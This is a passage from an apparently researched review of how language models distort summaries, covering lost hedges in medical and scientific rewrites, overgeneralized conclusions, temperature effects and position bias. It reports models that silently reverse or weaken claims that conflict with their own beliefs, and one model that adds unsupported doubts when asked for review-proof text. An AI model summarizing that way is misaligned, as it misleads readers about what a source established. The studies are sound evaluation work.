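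The researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but changes to X-ray sentences accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The changes may accumulate because X-ray reports contain about three times as many markers of doubt per 100 words as the scientific findings, which gives each round more of them to weaken, but the researchers did not test this. The result matters for any briefing built from summaries of other summaries.

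### Summarizing clinical notes

Rewriting a sentence is not the same as summarizing a document, where the model also decides what to leave out. Du and colleagues tested summarizing itself, on 1,200 hospital and pathology documents averaging 572 words. A program found 9,184 places where a cue such as "possible" applied to a medical condition, and sorted the cues into five levels:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
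- probable ("likely")
- possible ("cannot be excluded")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- not asserted, where the note mentions a condition only as something to check ("rule out")

At temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each wrote a handoff summary for the next doctor and rewrote the document in plain language for the patient.

With a plain instruction, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of the conditions. Of those they mentioned, they kept the original level of certainty for 34% to 46%, stated 38% to 45% as definite, moved 4% to 6% partway toward certainty, and added doubt to 1% to 2%. The remaining 8% to 16% fall into none of these groups. Multiplying the share mentioned by the share with certainty intact shows that only 11% to 24% of all the conditions reached the reader unchanged. Not every omission is a fault, since a summary has to leave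 things out, but a reader can't tell which of the remaining diagnoses were originally in doubt.

The shift toward certainty is far stronger here than in the sentence test, and the scoring may be part of the reason. Du and colleagues count a condition as definite when its cue is gone. If their program looks only for the same listed cues in the model's text, it could miss a doubt reworded for patients, such as "we don't yet know whether", and count the condition as definite. Also, more than a third of the cues are firm denials such as "no" and "denies", which express no doubt, and the published rates don't separate them from real hedges. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the program's extractions and judged 82% correct. The finding that two in five were made definite is therefore a rough estimate, though it was similar for all three models and both tasks.

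A separate test suggests that misunderstanding isn't why the models lose hedges. Given 500 short snippets and definitions of the five levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the right level 78% of the time, but it kept the right level for only 46% of the conditions in its handoff summaries. On the snippets, it was best at recognizing absence and worst at "possible", which it tended to confuse with neighbouring levels.

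### Sources that already overstate

A faithful summary can still overstate the evidence if its source does. Many publishers keep the full text of research papers behind paywalls, so a model may have only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had gpt-oss-120b read 14,149 articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, the strength of the main claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The three sections were about equal only in the humanities and social science journals.

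One likely reason is that authors set out the limits of their work in the discussion. A model that reads only the abstract would then start from an inflated claim, and any distortion it introduced would add to that. But Thelwall's test is indirect, because the model read each article in full and wrote no summaries. The study therefore doesn't measure how much more certain the claims in a summary become when the discussion is missing. He used a single model and made no comparison with human readers, arguing that what matters is how a model interprets the text. Anyone preparing a briefing can avoid the risk by giving the model the full paper, or at least its discussion.

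Abstracts may also be getting more certain. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared 44,946 machine-learning papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedging words in the abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3. The researchers think this fits with authors using models to edit their abstracts, because a general shift toward bolder writing should also have made assertive words more common. The evidence is suggestive at best, since authors could have cut hedges on their own and the data cover only one field.

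### Larger models, longer texts and human writers

The five models in the main sentence test were mostly small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues ran larger versions of three of them on the two tasks with the highest rates. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 69.5%, did slightly better than the smaller Gemini model, while GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did slightly worse than the smaller GPT model. Larger models therefore reduced the problem in some model families but did not eliminate it.

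The totals combine changes in both directions. Gemini 3.5 Flash made news rewrites more certain in 49.9% of cases and less certain in about 20%. GPT-5.4 made them more certain in only 15.1% and less certain in 31%. On X-ray sentences, however, GPT-5.4 increased certainty in 16.2% of cases and reduced it in about 3%. Most models overstate certainty on most tasks, but GPT-5.4 more often reduced it when rewriting news.

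The team also tested somewhat longer texts. The models paraphrased 500 research abstracts or summarized them in one sentence, and rewrote the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in the abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in the reports. These rates are lower than for single sentences, but the changes in the abstracts leaned more heavily toward certainty, with 3 to 11 claims made more certain for each one made less certain. The judge in this test first had to match each claim with its counterpart, and nobody has checked that step against human ratings. A 250-word abstract is also much shorter than a 100-page report, so the rate for long documents is unknown.

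People overstate findings too. Earlier studies cited by Belem and colleagues suggest that journalists and press officers inflate about 30% of scientific findings. When the team ran its own judge on human-written news sentences about the same 397 findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the paper, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because journalists may have had more context than a single sentence and were not trying to preserve its wording. Still, a briefing team can't assume that a human-written press report has kept the original caveats.

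### Models that add doubt

Some newer models instead make claims too tentative when the request invites caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that each would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the sentences that raised a doubt or limit the paragraph didn't support. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 such sentences per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08, and those by GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the GPT versions, had 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

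Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. They found that most of its retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the qualifications it added were of no use to a careful reader.

None of the models added unsupported doubts when asked only to polish a paragraph. Such doubts appeared when the prompt mentioned review, and also when it asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph without mentioning reviewers. In a task closer to summarizing, the models wrote paragraphs from a sheet of facts and results, with no mention of review in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra still added 0.98 unsupported qualifications per 100 words in discussion paragraphs, more than four times the rate of any other model. A reader might conclude that a well-supported finding is shaky, which can delay a decision.

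### Proposed causes

Nobody has established why models change certainty, but the experiments rule out some simple explanations. Removing the randomness from word choice increased the distortion, so randomness isn't the cause. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they assess as true and weaken those they assess as doubtful. They found almost no relation between each model's assessments of the 397 findings and the changes it made.

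A model's beliefs do affect how faithfully it summarizes a source that contradicts something it is confident about. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short reports, identical except for the central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and conflicted with them in the other. When given a plain instruction, every model summarized the conflicting version less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some of the unfaithful summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", while others reversed the claim without saying so. The gap almost vanished for moral and political questions, on which models have no firm belief. Models probably have no firm beliefs about most new scientific findings either, which would explain why Belem and colleagues saw no effect.

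Another explanation is that models learn how each kind of text usually sounds. Science journalism favours confident verbs, and in the news task Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often used openings such as "Researchers have" and "Scientists have". GPT-5.4 nano kept phrases like "We find" and distorted less. Radiology reports have set conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, which may be why models preserved more of the doubt in them. Genre can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing scientific findings without changing genre still altered certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases.

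Training on human preferences is the third possible cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and train the model toward the ones they prefer. If people prefer decisive answers, the model learns to leave out hedges. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that models began to favour expressions of certainty after such training, and that the human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites similar work by Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models hedge little because they prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness. Both findings concern the uncertainty models express in their own answers, so they don't show what happens to hedges in a text a model is rewriting.

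Zahraei and colleagues come closer because they tested summaries by versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. For Tulu-3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the gap between agreeable and disagreeable claims was 4.2 points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after preference training. But most of the added errors on sensitive topics were reversed claims, while weakened wording rose only from 2.3% to 4.9% of summaries. The experiment is good evidence that preference training can make summaries less faithful, but it doesn't show that this training removes hedges.

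### Asking the model to keep the hedges

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to preserve uncertainty. Du and colleagues repeated both of their tasks with a longer prompt that told the model not to add new information or turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table shows the results for the conditions that the models mentioned.

| Task and model | Certainty kept, plain prompt | Certainty kept, longer prompt | Made definite, plain prompt | Made definite, longer prompt |
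|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Handoff summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Handoff summary, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

The longer prompt helped most with summaries for doctors and least with plain-language versions, whose readers are the least able to spot a missing caveat. Unlike the ban on assumptions in the test with Balzac's novels, it didn't reduce the content of the summaries. The models mentioned 2 to 13 percentage points more of the conditions than before.

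Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, they lowered the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With the first two instructions, the models still tended to make statements more certain. After the third was added, increases and decreases in certainty were roughly balanced.

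That balance helps someone who reads a hundred summaries to form an overall picture, because the errors no longer all go in the same direction. It helps much less when someone must act on a single claim, since about four in ten rewrites still change how certain the claim sounds. The researchers suggest, but did not test, giving the model examples of rewrites that keep the original certainty or having a second program compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change the certainty.

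With newer models, the wording of the instruction affects how certain the output sounds. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, it added far more unsupported doubts than when asked only to polish the text. Asking a model to keep the source's degree of certainty looks safer than asking it to judge what that degree should be, although nobody has compared the two on summaries. An office can test its own prompt on a few dozen sentences, half hedged and half firm, by counting how many become more certain and how many become less.

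## Conclusions made broader than the evidence

A summary can make a broader claim than its source even if it keeps every hedge. In one clinical trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took the drug dulaglutide once a week for 26 weeks. It controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of an effect on body mass index, so a result from one trial reads like a general fact about the drug.

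A summary overgeneralizes when its conclusion covers more people, times or cases than the source's does. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found this error among the 4,900 model-written summaries they checked.

### Three ways to widen a claim

The researchers looked for three changes in wording. In the first, a claim about a specified group or quantity becomes a generic, a present-tense statement about a category that doesn't specify how many cases it covers. For example, "Children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children.

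A summary can broaden a conclusion by changing the past tense to the present. "The treatment reduced pain" describes the people in a study, while "the treatment reduces pain" extends the result to people today. A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation. A study may report that patients benefited from a therapy without advising doctors to prescribe it, perhaps because the researchers thought the evidence was too weak.

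| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified claim to generic | Disinformation harmed participants' climate beliefs, with a measured effect of −0.16 | ChatGPT-4: it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Past to present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats per day than avoiding caffeine | ChatGPT-3.5: coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
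| Description to recommendation | The findings have "immediate implications for government communicators" | Claude 2: communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" |

A single summary can change a claim in several ways, including some that this scheme doesn't record. An abstract about women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which changed the past tense to the present and an association to a cause.

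A summary can also broaden a claim while stating it less confidently. In a trial of patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3's summary stated that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective after such operations. It added a hedge but omitted the diagnosis and the time limit, so a check for missing hedges would not catch the broader claim.

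### Counting broad conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee collected the 25 most recent research abstracts as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and four covered many fields, including *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers also used 100 full articles on clinical studies, each with an expert-written summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

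Ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 summaries of the articles. The researchers used three prompts, though not all three with every model. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two coders labelled a text "generalized" if its results contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding claim, and "restricted" if they contained none. A third person, who didn't know where each text came from, labelled 100 of the texts. Agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

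The main measure, the overgeneralization rate, is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized originals. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalized and ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalized summaries of them, so its rate was 45%. The table gives this rate for the medical abstracts, the only set that the researchers gave to all ten models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
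|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| LLaMA 2 | 31% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |

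When summarizing abstracts, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt. The top figure is close to the maximum, because only 80 abstracts were narrow enough to broaden and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of them. LLaMA 3.3's odds of writing a generalized conclusion were about 39 times those of the original abstracts, but the difference in likelihood was smaller. With the plain prompt, 89 of its 100 summaries were generalized, compared with 20 of the original abstracts, or about 4.5 times as many.

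None of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals, but that result is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for the older versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries, twice the number of generalized abstracts and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. The researchers report a significant difference for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) and none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064), but neither difference is significant at the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set for this analysis.

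The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to be worse. The table supports this for LLaMA, which went from 31% to 69%, and to a lesser extent for Claude. The evidence is weaker for the GPT models, since the newest one did better than GPT-4 Turbo. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek also did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo.

Changes to generic claims were the most common kind. With the plain prompt, the four older models made them in 6.5% to 26.5% of their summaries of all 200 abstracts. They changed past tense to present in 5% to 21.5%, and description to recommendation in only 1.5% to 3%, though a recommendation can do more harm when the reader has to act on it. Most models narrowed conclusions much less often than they broadened them, and none did so in more than 8.5% of its summaries. Repeating the test several times gave similar results.

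The expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more general than the articles they described. The models' summaries of the same articles had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion, compared with the experts' summaries. That figure combines six sets of summaries, four of them by GPT-4 Turbo, and results varied widely between models. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include any Claude models.

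### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the plain prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 11% to 4%. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, although it lowered the rate for LLaMA 3.3 and raised it for DeepSeek.

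Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking more about a pink elephant when they try not to, though they note that the comparison is untested. A simpler possibility is that the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries. One broad claim makes a whole summary count as generalized, so a longer summary has more chances to include one, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

With the accuracy prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote fewer summaries that were too narrow (2 out of 200 instead of 9) and more that were too broad. This result, which summary length can't easily explain, suggests that the prompt shifted the wording towards general statements.

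The instruction also didn't tell the models what kind of inaccuracy to avoid. In prompt tests by Belem and colleagues, only the instruction that named certainty stopped models from raising it more often than they lowered it. An instruction that names scope might work similarly, for example by telling the model to keep the group studied, the period, the comparison and the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could add a past-tense instruction automatically, but they didn't test one.

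### The conflict over temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so they recommend temperature 0 for high-stakes summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion in scientific sentences, mostly by making them sound more certain. They note that their result also contrasts with earlier work, in which lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion when the task tightly constrained the content.

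Both results could be right, because always choosing the most likely word removes an error the model would make less than half the time but guarantees one it would make more than half the time. If a model would otherwise write "reduced" 60% of the time and the broader "reduces" 40% of the time, it always writes "reduced" at temperature 0. If those percentages are swapped, it always writes "reduces."

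The published rates roughly fit this explanation. With the plain prompt at temperature 0.7, the four older models broadened 11% to 47% of the abstracts that were not already generalized, so broadening was the less common outcome. In the certainty tests, which used temperature 1, four of five models made at least half of the most tentative findings sound more certain. But these rates are shares of whole texts, not probabilities of single words, so the match is only suggestive.

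If this explanation is right, temperature 0 should not help a model like LLaMA 3.3, which broadened 71 of the 80 narrow medical abstracts at temperature 0.7 with a plain prompt. This could be tested, but Peters and Chin-Yee report a single temperature effect across models, which can't confirm or rule it out.

The tasks also differed. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase scientific findings without copying phrases from the source, so the models couldn't preserve a hedge by copying the phrase that contained it. A model summarizing an abstract can repeat the original wording, including its tense and its limits, and temperature 0 may make such copying more likely.

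Neither result justifies a general rule about temperature until someone measures scope and certainty in the same summaries. An office that uses temperature 0 should check its summaries for errors in both.

### How people and models read generics

To help explain why models turn specific results into general statements, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether models interpret general statements differently from people. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, then took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and wrote each one three ways, as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that").

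The participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Participants and models rated on a five-point scale how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

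| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models gave higher ratings than laypeople did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that models overuse generics in summaries because they overrate their credibility.

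The study's data only partly support that explanation. The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, which fits the explanation. But DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it only 4% of the time, even though it rated generics as more widely applicable than any other group did.

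The effect of tense on the ratings may be more relevant. Laypeople thought a conclusion applied less widely when it was in the past tense, but judging from the published estimates, tense had little or no effect on the two models' ratings. A model that treats "reduced" and "reduces" as equally broad might not keep the past tense in a summary. But rating a sentence is a different task from summarizing an article, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause.

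Training may also contribute. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that scientists often overgeneralize in their own papers, so models may learn to do the same from their training text. They also suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. As support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralized less than most other new models. One model is weak evidence, especially since the Claude models, which were finished products, did as well or better.

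Models may also sometimes be right to generalize. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus, and far more than one trial supports the claim about statins. But when a summary relies on this wider knowledge, readers can no longer tell what the source established or where the extra support came from.

### How much weight the findings can bear

The most serious objection is that changing the tense may not make a conclusion broader. Writers often summarize research in the present tense, and many readers may see no difference between "coffee did not increase" and "coffee does not increase". This matters because tense seems to determine the main result. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee report exactly as many overgeneralized summaries as summaries that changed from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt.

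The likely reason is that generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary that turns a past result into a generic also changes the tense. Changes to generics were usually at least as common as changes in tense, which suggests that many summaries also lost a quantity. But the paper doesn't report how many summaries changed only the tense. For readers who consider that change harmless, the figures of 26% to 73% are upper limits.

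Still, tense does affect readers. Peters and colleagues found that, across all groups, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied. The effect was larger for psychologists and biomedical researchers than for laypeople, who still read past-tense claims quite broadly. Keeping the past tense will therefore help expert readers more than the public. It doesn't seem to reduce trust, since participants rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generics.

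A second objection is that Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the original conclusions were justified. A summary can broaden a claim that could justifiably have been broader, or faithfully repeat one that was already too broad. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized, including 88 of the 100 from the multidisciplinary journals. The researchers argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get what the text claims. But their comparison can't detect overstatement in the abstract itself, and Thelwall found such overstatement to be common outside the social sciences and humanities.

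The comparison with human writers is also demanding. Experts write *NEJM Journal Watch* for other experts, while press officers have more reason to exaggerate. The researchers didn't tell the models to write as experts. The odds ratio of 4.85 therefore measures how far three models fell short of careful specialists, not of people in general.

Finally, the researchers ran the newest models they tested in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026. The rates may have changed since then, and the researchers' advice to prefer Claude or older models may no longer hold.

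*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, on 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and required them to support each claim with an exact quotation. A model then judged whether the quotations supported the claim and, if not, why.

For each model, the judge found only 3 to 12 claims that covered a wider population than the quotation did. Claude Opus 5 had 9 among its 645 claims with a valid quotation, or 1.4%. Claims that strengthened a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must", were more common, at 6 to 40 per model. Claims that presented an association as a cause were rare.

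These rates are far below those of 2025, but the two tests measure different things. Guidelines already consist of general, present-tense recommendations, so the models had little chance to change a tense or turn a result into advice. The judge also gave each faulty claim only one label. It labeled most of them as adding details that weren't in the quotation, though some may also have been too broad. The study shows that current models rarely widen the population when answering questions from guidelines, but it doesn't show how they summarize trials.

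Quotations could help with overgeneralization, because a reader who sees "through 26 weeks" next to "is effective" can notice the missing time limit. Most of the models provided exact quotations for more than 90% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of all claims by Claude Opus 5 and 75.6% of those by GPT-5.4. Much of the missing support was in the guideline sections given to the models. Zhang and colleagues found that most models improved when the prompt required quotations to cover every point of a claim. For summaries of research, the prompt could require each quotation to include the group studied, the comparison and the period.

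## Information neglected because of where it stands

The order of the sources can also distort a summary. Suppose an office gives a model 20 situation reports, and only the tenth mentions a crack in a dam. If the model makes less use of the tenth report than of the first or the last, the summary may omit the crack, even though it would have included it if that report had come first. Researchers call this position bias, meaning that what a model uses or reports depends on where the information appears in the input.

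### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, demonstrated the effect using 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They placed that passage among 9, 19 or 29 others that a search program rated as relevant to the question but that didn't contain the answer. They then moved the answer passage from the beginning of the input towards the end, changed nothing else, and counted how often the model's reply contained the right answer.

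Models were most accurate when the answer came at the beginning or the end and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy could drop by more than 20 points depending on the answer's position, and at the worst position it was less accurate than with no passages.

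Larger context windows didn't help. Two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, had nearly the same accuracy at each position on inputs that fitted both. Confusing distractors didn't fully explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the passages with pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code, Claude 1.3 answered almost perfectly, but the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position among 300 pairs.

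People show a similar curve when they recall a list, remembering the first and last items best. But models' accuracy doesn't always follow this curve. *HELMET* (2024), a test suite for long inputs, extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. When those models summarize several reports, the first is therefore most at risk of being neglected.

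### Why the beginning and the end count for more

One cause is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens are available to more of the calculation than late ones. In an input of 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 positions can attend to the first token, but only 101 can attend to the 900th. The first few tokens often become "attention sinks", which receive a large share of the attention even when they carry almost no meaning. The end of the input benefits because many models encode the distance between tokens so that distant ones count for less, and the end is closest to where the model starts writing. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, name these two effects as the usual explanation for the U-shaped pattern.

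Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, studied whether the training task could cause this pattern. They trained three small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the models learned to start from the beginning. When the task was to repeat only the last one to seven words, the models recalled the end of the list best. Training on both tasks together gave the two smaller models a U-shaped recall curve. The largest, with about a billion parameters, still recalled nearly everything, though it now tended to start from either end.

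The researchers then disrupted the attention layers in which the first token drew more than 80% of the attention on average. Recall of whole lists got worse, especially at the beginning, and the two smaller models no longer showed a U-shaped curve. Recall of the last few words hardly changed. This is good evidence that attention sinks help give early items their advantage, at least in small models. The experiment also shows that a mixture of two ordinary demands is enough to create the curve, though not that the same mixture created it in commercial models, which learn from far more varied text.

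Later training can add a bias of its own. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. For answering questions from documents, the examples commonly list the documents in the order a search engine returned them, with the most convincing distractors first. Ma, Wang and colleagues worked out what an ideal reader would learn from such examples. If rⱼ is the probability that the document in position j holds the answer, then

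log rⱼ = log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) ÷ F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)] + constant

π(j) is the fraction of training examples with the answer in position j. F₁(xⱼ) is the probability that a document with the answer looks like xⱼ, the document in position j, and F₀ⱼ(xⱼ) is the probability that a distractor in that position does. Suppose 80% of answer documents have a certain look, as do 40% of distractors in position 1 but only 10% of those in position 20. The ratio of F₁ to F₀ⱼ is then 2 in position 1 and 8 in position 20, so a reader trained on these examples should learn to give the same document four times as much weight in position 20. If the examples shuffle the distractors and put the answer in a random position, π(j) and F₀ⱼ are the same for every position, and position carries no information.

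The team tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, on the same questions with the documents arranged in different ways. Keeping the documents in search order biased the model towards the end of the input. Placing the answer only in late positions strengthened that bias, and reversing the search order shifted it back. Position bias therefore comes partly from how developers arrange their training examples, so they can change it.

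### How large the gap is now

The most thorough recent measurement is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models 20 documents at a time, one of which held the answer, and placed it first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. Their measure is the gap between a model's best and worst positions:

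Δ = (highest accuracy over the five positions) − (lowest accuracy over the five positions)

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst document positions. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly when the document comes first, its best position, and 74% when it comes tenth, its worst, has a gap of 6 points. The models ran in their ordinary mode, without long reasoning.

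| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, every model with 30 billion parameters or more had a gap below 3 points, compared with 20 points or more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The gaps were wider in the other languages, averaging 4.0 points in Chinese and 4.6 in Arabic and Spanish. Both DeepSeek models, despite their size, had gaps above 6 points in Arabic. Most models still did slightly better at the beginning and end than in the middle.

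The smallest gaps may be mostly noise. With 500 questions, a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions. Δ is the best result minus the worst, so it can't fall below zero, and even a model with no position bias would show a small gap by chance. A gap of 2.1 points rather than 2.8 is therefore weak evidence that a model has less position bias.

The test was also easier than the one in 2023. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same collection of questions, so most were probably about something else, while the 2023 distractors were the passages a search engine ranked most relevant. Some of the improvement since 2023 must come from better models, but these figures don't show how much. Reports on a single crisis are more like the 2023 distractors, because they all discuss the same places and events.

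Li and colleagues found that thinking models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, were nearly immune to position bias. They base this on two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, whose accuracy varied less across positions in thinking mode. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 25, the model without thinking had failed to compare conflicting documents, and in 18 it had missed the most relevant document. They found no explanation for the other 22.

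Order can matter much more when a model chooses between options than when it looks for a fact. The same study moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from option A to option D. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, even when prompted to think step by step. Anyone who asks a model to pick the better of two summaries should therefore ask twice, with the order swapped, as Belem and colleagues did with their certainty judge.

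### A question gives the model something to look for

A model that shows only small gaps in these tests may still neglect information because of its position when it writes a summary. A question such as "Which dam is cracked?" contains words that the attention mechanism can match with the right passage, wherever it stands. The instruction "Summarize these reports" matches no passage better than another, so the model has to choose what matters, and position may have more influence on that choice. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody seems to have run the same documents through both tasks.

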